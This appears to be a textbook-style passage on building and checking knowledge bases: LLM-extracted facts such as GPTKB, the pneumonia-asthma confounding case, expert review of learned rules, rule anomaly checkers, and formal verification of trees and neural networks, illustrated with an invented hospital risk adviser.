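Researchers built the knowledge base GPTKB entirely from what a language model had learned in training. They began by asking the model for facts about one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Each answer took the form of a triple, such as "Merlion statue, designer, Lim Nang Seng". They then asked about any new names in the answers. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) continued this for ten rounds with GPT-4.1. They collected 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects in 18 days, at a cost of $14,136.

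An automated check of 1,000 random triples by web search found that 75.5% were true, 5% plausible and 19.5% false. A manual check of 100 others found 75% true and 14% false, and some of the rest made no sense. If the automated figures hold for the whole collection, it contains more than 19 million false statements.

The search could not verify the existence of 11.3% of the subjects. In a milder version of NELL's problem, if the model invents a person in one answer, the program then queries it about that person, and the knowledge base gains a whole entry about someone who does not exist. The average entry has 16 triples.

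The ontology has faults too. Hu and colleagues reduced the number of classes from 220,000 to 32,000 by merging those with similar names. But "human", with about 139,000 members, is still a separate class from "person", the most common one, so a rule about persons will miss anyone listed only as a human. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) presents a smaller version, with 38.4 million triples, that distinguishes between things with the same name during construction, but its content still comes entirely from a model's memory.

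Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025) got much better results in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, where they used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 to build small expert systems on chosen topics, such as the writer H. P. Lovecraft. They checked 250 facts and found 99.2% correct. Their topics were narrow, while GPTKB moved further from its starting point with every layer. Some of their relations were also as vague as "related to", and such statements are rarely false. The pneumonia adviser needs exact thresholds and exceptions, which are harder to recall.

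Bae's experiment gives some idea of how well a model recalls exact numbers. In his first run, the model had no legal text but worked inside the project's folder, and it gave the correct revenue ceiling every time. Bae withdrew this run after finding the names of evaluation files in its logs. When he isolated the model, it gave the right ceiling in only 60% of the same cases. Yet programs written from memory agreed with his reading 93.9% of the time. Only about 12% of the company-years had revenue within 20% of the ceiling, so a wrong ceiling often didn't change the result. Similarly, a wrong blood pressure threshold could pass a test if most test patients had readings far from it.

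A fact recalled by a language model has no traceable source. If the reviewer asks the model for one, it may name a real document that does not support the fact, so she has to find and read the document herself. Checking the fact with a second model may not reveal an error, because both models may have learned it from the same texts. When Hu and colleagues compared what GPT and Llama models returned about the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, both gave a wrong date of birth.

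### Less writing and more review

Garrido-Merchán and Puente believe that language models can supply more knowledge than interviews with an expert, and that the expert then only has to correct the errors. If they are right, the models would ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Simpson and colleagues make the more modest claim that having a model write rules moves the uncertainty from each decision to the rules, where people can audit it. In their pilot on UK immigration cases, solicitors still review the results and make the decisions.

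How much work this saves depends on the task. The lung cancer guideline produced 56 rules. If three clinicians each spent ten minutes on every rule, the review would take 28 hours of their time in total, which is manageable for a hospital. GPTKB cost about a dollar for every 7,000 triples, but checking all 100 million at one minute each would take one person more than 800 working years. A builder who wants reviewed knowledge therefore has to collect far less than the model can produce. Even for guidelines, the saving is unproven, because Gupta and colleagues did not compare the time their method takes with the time it takes to write the rules by hand.

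Translating a guideline also leaves part of Michie's original problem unsolved, because the guideline contains only what a committee of experts managed to put into words. A language model can encode that text quickly but cannot recover from it what the committee left out. The model's training data may contain some of the missing knowledge, scattered across case reports and textbooks, but a hospital that uses this knowledge is relying on what the model retained from training.

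Knowledge recalled by a language model is safest to use where a false item would do little damage. For the invented adviser, the hospital could ask a model to list groups of patients whose normal readings might be misleading, and give the list to the clinicians before the hazard analysis. The clinicians would need only a few minutes to rule out a group that is not at risk. If the list includes a group they had overlooked, such as patients on chemotherapy, they could look up the evidence and write the missing constraint themselves.

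## Reviewing learned knowledge with experts

Clinicians can also review rules that an algorithm has learned from patient records. A 1990s research project on pneumonia showed why high accuracy on test cases cannot replace such a review. The project aimed to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, to cut costs and avoid unnecessary hospital stays.

### The pneumonia project

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the project's rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Their data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The program learned from 9,847 of these patients, and the team tested its rules on the other 4,352. The clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients classed as low risk. The rules met this target when the team made a missed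 death count 30 times as much as a false alarm. They classed 1,521 test patients as low risk, of whom 15 died. But they also classed most survivors as high risk, so overall accuracy was only 44.6%, compared with 89.9% when both errors counted equally.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the same patients. The methods included rules, a neural network and logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. When each method was set to label the same share of patients as likely survivors, the error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

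The methods differed more on a second set of 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compares them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a bad outcome than to a random patient who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The best neural network scored 0.86, the rules 0.85 and logistic regression 0.77. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 with half as many training cases, so part of the gap may come from how the team selected variables for it.

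Rich Caruana, who trained the networks, later explained why the team did not use them on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The project's own papers do not include this rule. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) recounts that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. This care worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients.

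The doctors' explanation was an expert judgement, and Caruana's accounts include no measurements to confirm it. Every patient in the first data set was in hospital, yet a later model showed the same asthma pattern in that data. Admission alone therefore cannot account for the difference. If the doctors were right, asthmatics must have received faster or more intensive care than other inpatients.

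The researchers assumed that the network had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without asthmatics or recording every asthmatic as a death. But they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The team decided to use only models that people could understand, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight.

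The worry about other patterns was justified. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the first data set. It showed lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease. Caruana also lists heart disease, and says that the old rule learner had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease. These patients, too, may get care sooner and receive more of it. If the team had corrected the network only for asthma, it would probably have deployed a system with these other faults.

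### Risk under the treatment given

The fault is more general than asthma. For patients with a given set of findings, hospital records show

recorded death rate = Σ (share who received treatment t) × (death rate under treatment t)

where the sum runs over all the treatments that such patients received. An adviser that helps to decide whether to admit someone needs a different number, the death rate if that person goes home. Suppose that all 30 asthmatics with low blood pressure in the invented hospital went straight to intensive care. Their recorded death rate of 3.3% is then the death rate under intensive care, and the records contain no information about what would have happened to them at home.

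More records of the same kind would not help, because none would describe such a patient who went home. Caruana gave a similar example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, saying that if a hospital gives every patient with certain heart conditions a daily aspirin, its data can never show the risk of going without it. In the pneumonia project, the network's error rate had almost stopped falling after about 3,000 training cases, so more records would have barely improved its accuracy either.

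Cooper and colleagues (1997) knew about this limitation and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ideally, they wrote, a trial would assign patients to home or hospital at random, but this would be unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested instead randomly choosing which clinicians could use the decision aid, then comparing how the two groups' patients fared.

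Including outpatients, as the second data set did, solves only part of the problem. In that data set, the network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, but doctors had admitted 132 of them. Cooper and colleagues (2005) acknowledge that nobody knows how those 132 would have fared at home. Their published counts imply that 3 of the 132 had a bad outcome even in hospital, compared with 2 of the 262 patients whom the doctors had also sent home. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but the doctors may have noticed warning signs missing from the records.

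Removing the asthma column does not fix the problem, because other columns carry some of the same information. For example, the pneumonia data also recorded wheezing, so a model trained without the asthma column could attribute part of the lower risk to wheezing. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends keeping suspect columns during training, so that the model ties the pattern to those columns and a reviewer can find it there, and then editing the model.

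Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. An insurer that wants to predict its costs should use the asthma pattern, because asthmatics will keep receiving the same care. The pattern becomes dangerous when the prediction determines who gets that care. A reviewer therefore has to know what the system will be used for before judging any of its rules.

### The price of replacing R2

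R2, the invented adviser's rule for asthmatics with low blood pressure, has the same fault. Suppose the physicians replace R2 and R3 with a single rule, "if blood pressure is low, then the risk class is high". The adviser then gives the same answers as the simpler tree that tests only blood pressure, and its results on the hospital's 1,000 recorded patients change as follows:

| | With R2 | After the edit |
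|---|---|---|
| Patients classed as high risk | 170 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 59 | 60 |
| Share of them who died | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Patients classed as low risk | 830 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 41 | 40 |
| Share of them who died | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Patients classed correctly | 848 | 820 |

The safer rule base scores worse on most of these measures. A smaller share of the patients it flags die, and its accuracy falls by 2.8 percentage points. The death rate in the low-risk group rises slightly, because the 30 asthmatics no longer in it had a death rate below the group's average.

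These measures count the 29 surviving asthmatics as false alarms, although some may have survived only because they were in intensive care. If all 30 had gone home and had the same death rate as other patients with low pressure, about 10 would have died instead of 1. The recorded outcomes can't show this benefit, so a team that accepts only edits that improve its test score will keep R2. The hospital must therefore allow safety edits to lower the score, as long as someone gives a clinical reason.

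### Models that show each factor's effect

The readable model that revealed the chest pain pattern was a generalized additive model. It adds up a separate contribution from each factor:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant and each xⱼ is a factor such as age. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. In an additive model, f can take any shape, so it can represent the danger of both very low and very high temperatures. A reviewer can look at a graph of each f and redraw it. A rise of one point on the graph multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, whatever the patient's other readings are.

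Fitting this kind of model to the invented hospital's table gives β₀ = −2.58 and these contributions:

| Factor | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | +1.75 | −0.44 |
| Asthma | −1.33 | +0.15 |

For an asthmatic with low pressure, the total is −2.58 + 1.75 − 1.33 = −2.16, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A physician can easily see the −1.33 for asthma and question it without understanding the rest of the model. If she sets both asthma values to zero, the predicted risk for every patient with low pressure becomes about 30%. The average prediction hardly changes, because each factor's contributions average zero over the hospital's patients.

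A simple sum cannot represent how two factors change each other's effect, so the model that Caruana and colleagues used also included ten terms for pairs of factors, which a reviewer sees as coloured maps. On the first pneumonia data set, this readable model was no less accurate than logistic regression or random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests.

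Pair terms make editing riskier, however. In the invented table, asthma is associated with a much larger fall in deaths among patients with low blood pressure than among the others. To reflect this, a pair term for asthma and blood pressure would subtract another 1.21 points for asthmatics with low pressure and add 1.24 for those without it. If the physician then deleted only the asthma term, the model would predict a lower risk for an asthmatic with low pressure (11.5%) than for one without it (14.4%), even though the first patient is sicker. She therefore has to review every term that contains asthma before she changes any of them.

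The graphs also reveal problems in the data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the database used zero for both "normal" and "not measured". The model also predicted a lower risk for patients without a recorded blood urea test, probably because doctors do not order it for people who look healthy. An adviser that used this pattern would treat a forgotten test as a sign of low risk, the hazard that constraint S3 is meant to prevent.

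### A review procedure

The hospital should bring in physicians who know how it treats patients as well as how the disease behaves, since the fault in R2 lies in the treatment. Before they see a rule, they should write down which way they expect each factor to affect the risk. A rule is much easier to rationalise once it is on the screen. The reviewer then sees a summary like this one for R2:

| Item | R2 |
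|---|---|
| Rule | If blood pressure is low and the patient has asthma, then the risk class is low |
| Support | 30 of 1,000 patients |
| Exceptions | 1 death |
| Direction of effect | Among patients with low pressure, asthma goes with a fall in the death rate from 34.7% to 3.3% |
| Safety constraints | Breaks S1 |
| Treatment received | Not recorded |

An expert reviewing a learned rule should be able to open the records of the patients it was learned from, especially those who are exceptions to it. If the rule uses a numeric cut-off, she also needs to see how many patients had readings near it.

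Support and exceptions alone make R2 look sound. The pneumonia project measured a rule's strength by adding one to its number of correct predictions and dividing by the total number of predictions plus the number of classes. R2 scores 30/32, or 0.94, and R1, the rule for patients whose pressure is not low, scores 0.95. No measure based only on the recorded outcomes can distinguish them, so the reviewer needs to ask about the care behind them:

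- Is the direction of effect what you expected?
- Did these patients reach hospital sooner, or receive different care from other patients?
- Would the rule still be true if doctors followed the system's advice?
- What does a blank or a zero in this column mean?
- For which patients would the rule be wrong?
- Does a cut-off coincide with a policy or a habit?

The last question comes from Caruana's warning that sudden jumps in risk at round numbers are almost always caused by human decisions. A jump at age 65, for example, might reflect retirement or insurance rules.

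If a rule fails these questions, the reviewer can delete it, change its conclusion, narrow its conditions or replace it. As the truncation example showed, deleting R2 may still leave its patients classed as low risk. The pneumonia project's rule models took a weighted vote of all matching rules, with stronger rules counting for more, so the remaining rules could have outweighed any correction for asthmatics. After each edit, an engineer should run the whole knowledge base on all recorded cases and list the patients whose class changed. The reviewer should check that list as well as the rule.

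An expert reviewing an additive model can set a term to zero, reverse it or redraw part of its graph. She can also require that a curve never fall. The pneumonia model showed risk dropping above the age of 100, and an algorithm can remove such a drop by averaging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order.

Finally, she records the old rule, the new one, her name, the date and her reason. For R2, she might write, "Asthmatics with low pressure probably survived because of intensive care. The adviser would deny them that care." She should also record how the change affected the test results and what evidence would justify reopening the decision, such as data on similar patients who received ordinary treatment. Without this record, a later engineer may notice that accuracy fell by 2.8 points and restore R2.

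### How often reviewers find faults

Few studies have directly measured how well people review learned rules. The closest recent figures for human experts come from a different task. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could recognise errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, which were the largest. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often disagreed with the AI's. A rule review should therefore end with a decision to keep, change or remove each rule, because a reviewer's doubts don't change the knowledge base on their own.

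*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) planted faults in medical models and had a language model look for them by submitting invented patients. Eight of the faults each reversed the effect of one factor. The language model found seven of them in all three attempts. It always missed the eighth, which changed the predictions least, by an average of 0.58 points on the same scale as the additive model above. It always found a fault that affected only 1% of patients, but that fault changed their predictions by 3.85 points. These results provide little evidence about human reviewers, but they suggest that a hospital could have a program search for reversed effects before physicians begin their review.

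In both experiments, large errors were easier to catch than small ones. The asthma rule was easy to question because it was short and contradicted what doctors believed. An error would be much harder to notice in a rule that got the direction right but understated the danger by half.

Larger rule sets are also harder to review. The pneumonia project's rule models contained between 90 and 427 rules, averaging 204. At ten minutes per rule, one physician would need 34 hours to review an average model, and would still have to work out how the rules combine. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes two patterns that make this difficult. Several rules about the same factors can apply to one patient and push the prediction in opposite directions, and rules with nested cut-offs can add up so that no single boundary is visible. The paper examines how often these patterns occur but does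 not test how many faults they cause reviewers to miss.

Rules can also contain conditions that make no difference. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) notes that paths through decision trees can include many such conditions. If the physicians corrected R2 by changing only its conclusion, the adviser would have separate rules for low pressure with and without asthma, and both would conclude "high". A later reviewer could easily assume that asthma still mattered. Engineers should simplify the rules before each review.

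Additive models can also become too large for experts to review in full. Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, and they suggested sorting the terms by importance. Of their measures of importance, the best for a safety review is the largest contribution a term can make to the prediction for any one patient. If the terms were sorted by their effect on overall accuracy, the term for a factor that endangers only a few patients would appear near the end of the list, and reviewers might never reach it.

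A hospital can estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by planting some of its own. Suppose it plants 10, and the physicians find 6 of them along with 9 real ones. If real faults were as easy to find as planted ones, there would be about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real faults, so 6 would remain. This estimate is probably too low, because a confounded rule agrees with the data and comes with a plausible explanation, while a planted fault may do neither.

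### True but surprising rules

Experts may delete whatever contradicts their beliefs, and a hospital that keeps only familiar rules gains little from learning. There is some evidence for this concern. Medical experts on the pneumonia project had divided measurements such as age into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01 because the ranges left out some useful information.

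Some surprising patterns may well be real. In the pneumonia model, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients, whereas risk normally rises with age. Caruana and colleagues suggest this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers. A physician who deleted the pattern because it seemed wrong could endanger young cancer patients.

A plausible explanation is weak evidence that a pattern is real, because people can usually find one. The drop in risk above age 100 might mean that people who live that long are unusually robust, or it might be an accident, since the data contained very few of them. The researchers mention both possibilities and think the drop is probably not real. To check, a hospital can retrain the model on different samples of its patients, or compare the graph with one from another hospital or another year. These checks can expose chance patterns, but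 not the asthma pattern, which would appear wherever doctors treat asthmatics aggressively.

When a rule surprises the reviewer, someone should therefore investigate it, and she should change it only if she has a specific reason. She has one for R2, because she can name the treatment that probably produced the pattern and explain how the adviser would withdraw that treatment. If she merely finds a rule odd, the hospital can keep it out of the adviser during the investigation, provided that leaving it out does not lower anyone's risk class.

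The harm from a mistaken edit also depends on whether it raises or lowers risk classes. If asthma somehow did protect patients with low blood pressure, replacing R2 would put at most 30 people in every 1,000 in hospital beds they did not need. Wrongly deleting the warning about young cancer patients could lead to deaths. The hospital can therefore let one physician approve an edit that only raises risk classes, and ask for a second opinion and supporting data before accepting one that lowers them.

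## Checking the knowledge base by logic and proof

Physicians who review rules one at a time can easily miss how the rules combine. A program can compare every rule with every other, and it can sometimes prove that no possible patient record leads to a forbidden answer. Engineers first used such programs to find mistakes in hand-written rules, and later to check learned trees and neural networks.

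### Four anomalies

In 1982 a group at Stanford wrote the Rule Checker Program for ONCOCIN, an expert system for cancer treatment. Later tools used differing definitions of the faults they checked for. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) gave the field a common set of four anomalies, defined in formal logic. An anomaly is a symptom of a probable error, and a person has to decide whether the error is real.

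| Anomaly | Two rules that show it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | If someone is a professor and has tenure, then she is faculty. If someone is a professor, then she is faculty. | The first rule adds nothing. |
| Ambivalence | If someone is a teaching assistant, then she is staff. If someone is a teaching assistant and enrolled, then she is a student. | An enrolled teaching assistant is both staff and a student, which the experts have declared impossible. |
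| Circularity | If someone has a degree, then she is a graduate. If someone is a graduate, then she has a degree. | Each conclusion depends on the other. |
| Deficiency | If the size is small, then the cost is low. If the size is large, then the cost is high. | No rule covers medium. |

A tool finds the redundant rule about professors by comparing rules in pairs. The rule has the same conclusion as a shorter one and contains all of the shorter rule's conditions. A knowledge base of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 400 rules need 79,800 comparisons, which is little work for a computer. But a rule can also be redundant because of several others combined. If A leads to B and B leads to C, a third rule from A to C is unnecessary. EVA, a tool from Lockheed, detects this by removing a rule, assuming its conditions and trying to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules.

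Contradictions can also be hard to spot when they appear only at the end of a long chain of rules. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, works out the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. For example, "staff" needs only {teaching assistant}, and "student" needs {teaching assistant, enrolled}. An expert must first declare that no one can be both staff and a student, because the tool cannot infer this. The tool then merges the two sets and reports a contradiction if the merged set could describe a real person. It took ten hours to check 570 rules on a 1980s workstation.

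A tool checks for circularity by drawing an arrow from each rule to every rule that uses its conclusion, then looking for a path that returns to its starting point.

Deficiency takes more computation to find than any other anomaly. Checking that some rule covers every combination of inputs is impractical, since 49 attributes with three values each have about 2.4 × 10²³ combinations. COVER, which Preece's group developed at Concordia University, checks only combinations of attributes that appear together in existing rules or chains of rules, starting with the smallest. For a knowledge base of that size, it generated about 11,000 combinations. Preece acknowledges in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that COVER may not detect a missing rule about two attributes if the builder never connected them in a rule.

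### What the tools found in real systems

In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five knowledge bases that their developers had already tested and delivered to users. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* gives the number of anomalies in four of them.

| System | Purpose | Rules or similar objects | Redundancy | Ambivalence | Circularity | Deficiency |
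|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | Fault diagnosis, NASA | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| TAPES | Choosing adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| DISPLAN | Health care planning, UK | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | Fault diagnosis, Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

Some of these errors were serious. NASA's system diagnosed faults in the jet pack that astronauts wore for spacewalks. One rule was supposed to report that the automatic attitude hold had failed to correct a roll. The rule should have required both the attitude hold and the gyroscope to be on, but it required the attitude hold to be off. The gyroscope could not be on while the attitude hold was off, so the rule could never fire.

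Two rules in DISPLAN each looked sensible when read alone, but they gave "going home" different values for homeless patients. One set it to "no", and the other set every home assessment category, including "going home", to "irrelevant".

Other reports were false alarms. COVER reported a missing rule in DMS1 for the case in which someone had replaced a fuse that had not blown, which nobody would do. The table does not count this report. Preece and Shinghal found that three kinds of anomaly were least likely to be errors: a general rule that backs up a more specific one, a deliberate loop, and a missing rule for a case where the system should do nothing. The most useful checks also needed the least computation. They look for conditions that nothing can satisfy and conclusions that nothing uses.

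These counts do not include the errors COVER missed, but researchers can estimate how many it missed by planting faults. Preece reviews the few such experiments in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*. In one, on two systems for nuclear power, groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many planted faults as groups without one, in 18% less time. Those using an enhanced version of COVER found 59% of the planted faults.

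Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, planted about 25 faults in each of three copies of a 207-rule system that supervised satellite batteries. They checked the copies with a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a tool that generates test cases. Together the tools found at least 61% of the faults in each copy, and fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. A builder should therefore use several kinds of check and still expect them to miss a substantial share of faults.

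### R2 passes all four checks

The planted faults were human mistakes, such as typing errors, wrong values and forgotten conditions. An induction algorithm makes a different kind of mistake, and these tools can miss it completely. The invented adviser's learned rules were:

- R1: if blood pressure is not low, then the risk class is low.
- R2: if blood pressure is low and the patient has asthma, then the risk class is low.
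- R3: if blood pressure is low and the patient does not have asthma, then the risk class is high.

Because the rules come from a decision tree, every complete record follows exactly one path and fires exactly one rule, so no two rules can contradict each other and no complete record is left without a class. No rule uses a risk class as a condition, so the rules cannot form a loop. Deleting any rule would leave some patients without a class, so none is redundant. R2 passes these checks but is still dangerous, because it reflects the treatment that asthmatics received.

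The tools become more useful when someone changes the rules. If pruning removes R2, a deficiency check reports that no rule covers low pressure with asthma. A physician reading the two remaining rules could overlook that gap. AQ's rules can overlap and leave gaps from the start, so these checks are more important for them than for a tree.

Preece explains that anomaly checkers examine only the form of the rules and use no knowledge of the real world, but an expert can supply some of that knowledge. Suppose she declares that "blood pressure is low" and "risk class is low" must never occur together, which is the constraint S1. KB-Reducer's method finds two sets of inputs that lead to a low risk class, {pressure not low} and {pressure low, asthma}. The second is compatible with low pressure, so the tool would report R2.

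### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An engineer can ask the same question of a solver, a general program that searches for values that make a set of logical statements true. Write L for "blood pressure is low", A for "the patient has asthma" and C for "the adviser classes the patient as low risk". R1 and R2 are the only rules that give a low class, so

C = (not L) or (L and A)

S1 forbids L and C from being true together, so the engineer uses the solver to look for a case in which both are true. If L is true, the first half of the formula is false, and C is true exactly when A is true. The solver returns low pressure (L) with asthma (A), which fires R2. Engineers call this case a counterexample, and a physician can read it as a description of a patient.

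After the physicians' edit, which classifies everyone with low pressure as high risk, the formula becomes C = not L. The solver reports that L and C cannot both be true, which proves that the adviser satisfies S1 for every possible record.

Two yes-or-no attributes have four combinations of values, which a person can check by hand, but sixty have about 10¹⁸. A modern solver avoids trying them all by choosing a value for one attribute and working out what follows. When this leads to a contradiction, the solver records the choices that caused it and never tries that combination again. Some problems still take too long to solve, but rule bases written by people are usually far from the worst case.

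Solvers can also handle numbers, so they can find errors that running the rules on the hospital's recorded patients would miss. Suppose no recorded patient had a systolic pressure between 84 and 97, and the learning program set its cut-off at 85. R1 then gives a low class to everyone with a pressure of 85 or more, while S1 forbids a low class below 90. The solver might return a patient with a pressure of 87. The recorded patients would not expose this conflict because none had a pressure in the range where the two rules disagree.

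S3 forbids assigning a class when a required measurement is missing. Whether a program satisfies it depends on how the program handles missing values. Some programs follow the more common branch of the tree. In the invented hospital, 800 of 1,000 patients did not have low pressure, so such a program applies R1 to a patient whose pressure was not measured. To check S3, the engineer adds "missing" as a third value for blood pressure, describes this behaviour to the solver and asks it to find a record with missing pressure that receives a class. Any such record is a counterexample to S3, and its class is always "low".

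C4.5's method of splitting a case across the branches also violates S3. For a patient without asthma, it combines the death rates as 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 34.7% = 10.9%, which is just above the hospital's 10% threshold, so the class is high. For a patient with asthma, the result is 4.7%, so the class is low. The solution is a rule that runs before the tree and returns "no class" when the pressure is missing. A deficiency check on R1 to R3 might report the missing measurement as a gap in the rules, but filling that gap with a default class would recreate the hazard.

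The solver therefore needs an accurate description of the inference engine as well as the rules. The description should include the order in which rules fire, because the first hand-written version of the adviser used rule 3 only when no other rule had assigned a class.

To check S2, the engineer gives the solver two copies of the rules and two records that are identical except that one vital sign is worse in the second. She then asks it to find a pair in which the second record gets the lower class. No such pair exists for R1 to R3. When pressure falls, a patient without asthma moves from low to high, and an asthmatic stays low. R2 obeys S2 but breaks S1, so proving that the rules meet one constraint does not show that they meet the others.

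### Ensembles of trees

An ensemble adds up the scores of many decision trees, often hundreds, and usually predicts better than one tree. It is much harder to review, because a patient's class depends on which leaf she reaches in every tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. For example, one leaf may require a pressure below 85 and another a pressure above 97.

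Suppose an invented ensemble of two trees classes patients as low risk when their total score is below 2. Patients with low blood pressure get these scores:

| | Fast breathing | Normal breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tree 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

An approximate method adds the lowest score from each tree, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. No real total can be lower than this, so a result of 2 or more would have proved S1. A result of 1 neither proves nor disproves S1. Here it is a false alarm, because the two lowest scores would require a patient who breathes both normally and fast. An exact method considers only leaves that a single patient can reach together. It finds a total of 2 in both cases, which proves S1.

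Exact methods can be slow and approximate ones inconclusive, so many tools combine them in a procedure called branch and bound. They start with the quick estimate. If that is inconclusive, they split the patients into groups, here by breathing rate, and repeat the estimate for each group until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

### Neural networks and collision avoidance

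The same approach works for neural networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind in this research. A ReLU unit is on when its weighted total is positive, and it then outputs that total. Otherwise it outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰, so an exact method has to rule out huge groups of patterns at once.

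Approximate methods pass ranges of values through the network. Suppose t is a breathing rate rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one unit outputs t, another outputs 1 − t, and the risk score is their sum. Each unit's output ranges from 0 to 1, so a simple method gives a range of 0 to 2 for the score, although the score is always 1. Better methods carry the formulas t and 1 − t forward instead of ranges, so t cancels in the sum. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification competition, combines such a method with branch and bound.

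The founding case was ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its advice came from a table too large for the onboard computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it. Each network takes five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and gives one of five answers, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that proved some safety properties of these networks and found inputs that violated others. One such property is that a network must not answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Like S1, this property names a class of cases and an answer the system must never give for them.

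Engineers could state that property exactly because each input is a physical quantity. It is much harder for the pneumonia adviser's X-ray network, since nobody can define "a lung with shadowing" as a range of pixel values. Researchers therefore often prove robustness instead. They take one image x₀ and a small number ε and show that

class(x) = class(x₀) for every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε

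A robustness proof shows that the network assigns the same class to every slightly altered version of one image, but not that the class is right. If the network wrongly classifies a patient's lungs as clear, the proof shows only that it would make the same mistake on every slightly altered copy of her image. The proof also does not cover the next patient, or the same patient on a different scanner, which may change many pixels by more than ε.

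### The size of network that tools can check

Since 2020 the developers of these tools have compared them at an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. These are some of the sets, with the average time allowed per problem calculated from the published totals:

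| Problem set | Weights per network | Inputs | Problems | Average time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| Classifying large images (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

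The table lists problems the organisers considered worth attempting, and tools may run out of time on any of them. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because a property that allows only tiny changes to one image may be easier to prove than one that covers every possible input to a small network. A hospital network that turns a dozen measurements into a risk score is within the size range these tools regularly attempt. Even VGG-16, the largest network in the table, has only 138 million weights, while large language models have billions. A builder who has a language model write rules can avoid this size limit by checking the rules instead of the model.

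S2 is a monotonicity property, which involves two runs of the same network. The older standard format for stating properties could not express this, but the 2026 version can. One of the new problem sets concerns monotonicity in collision-avoidance networks.

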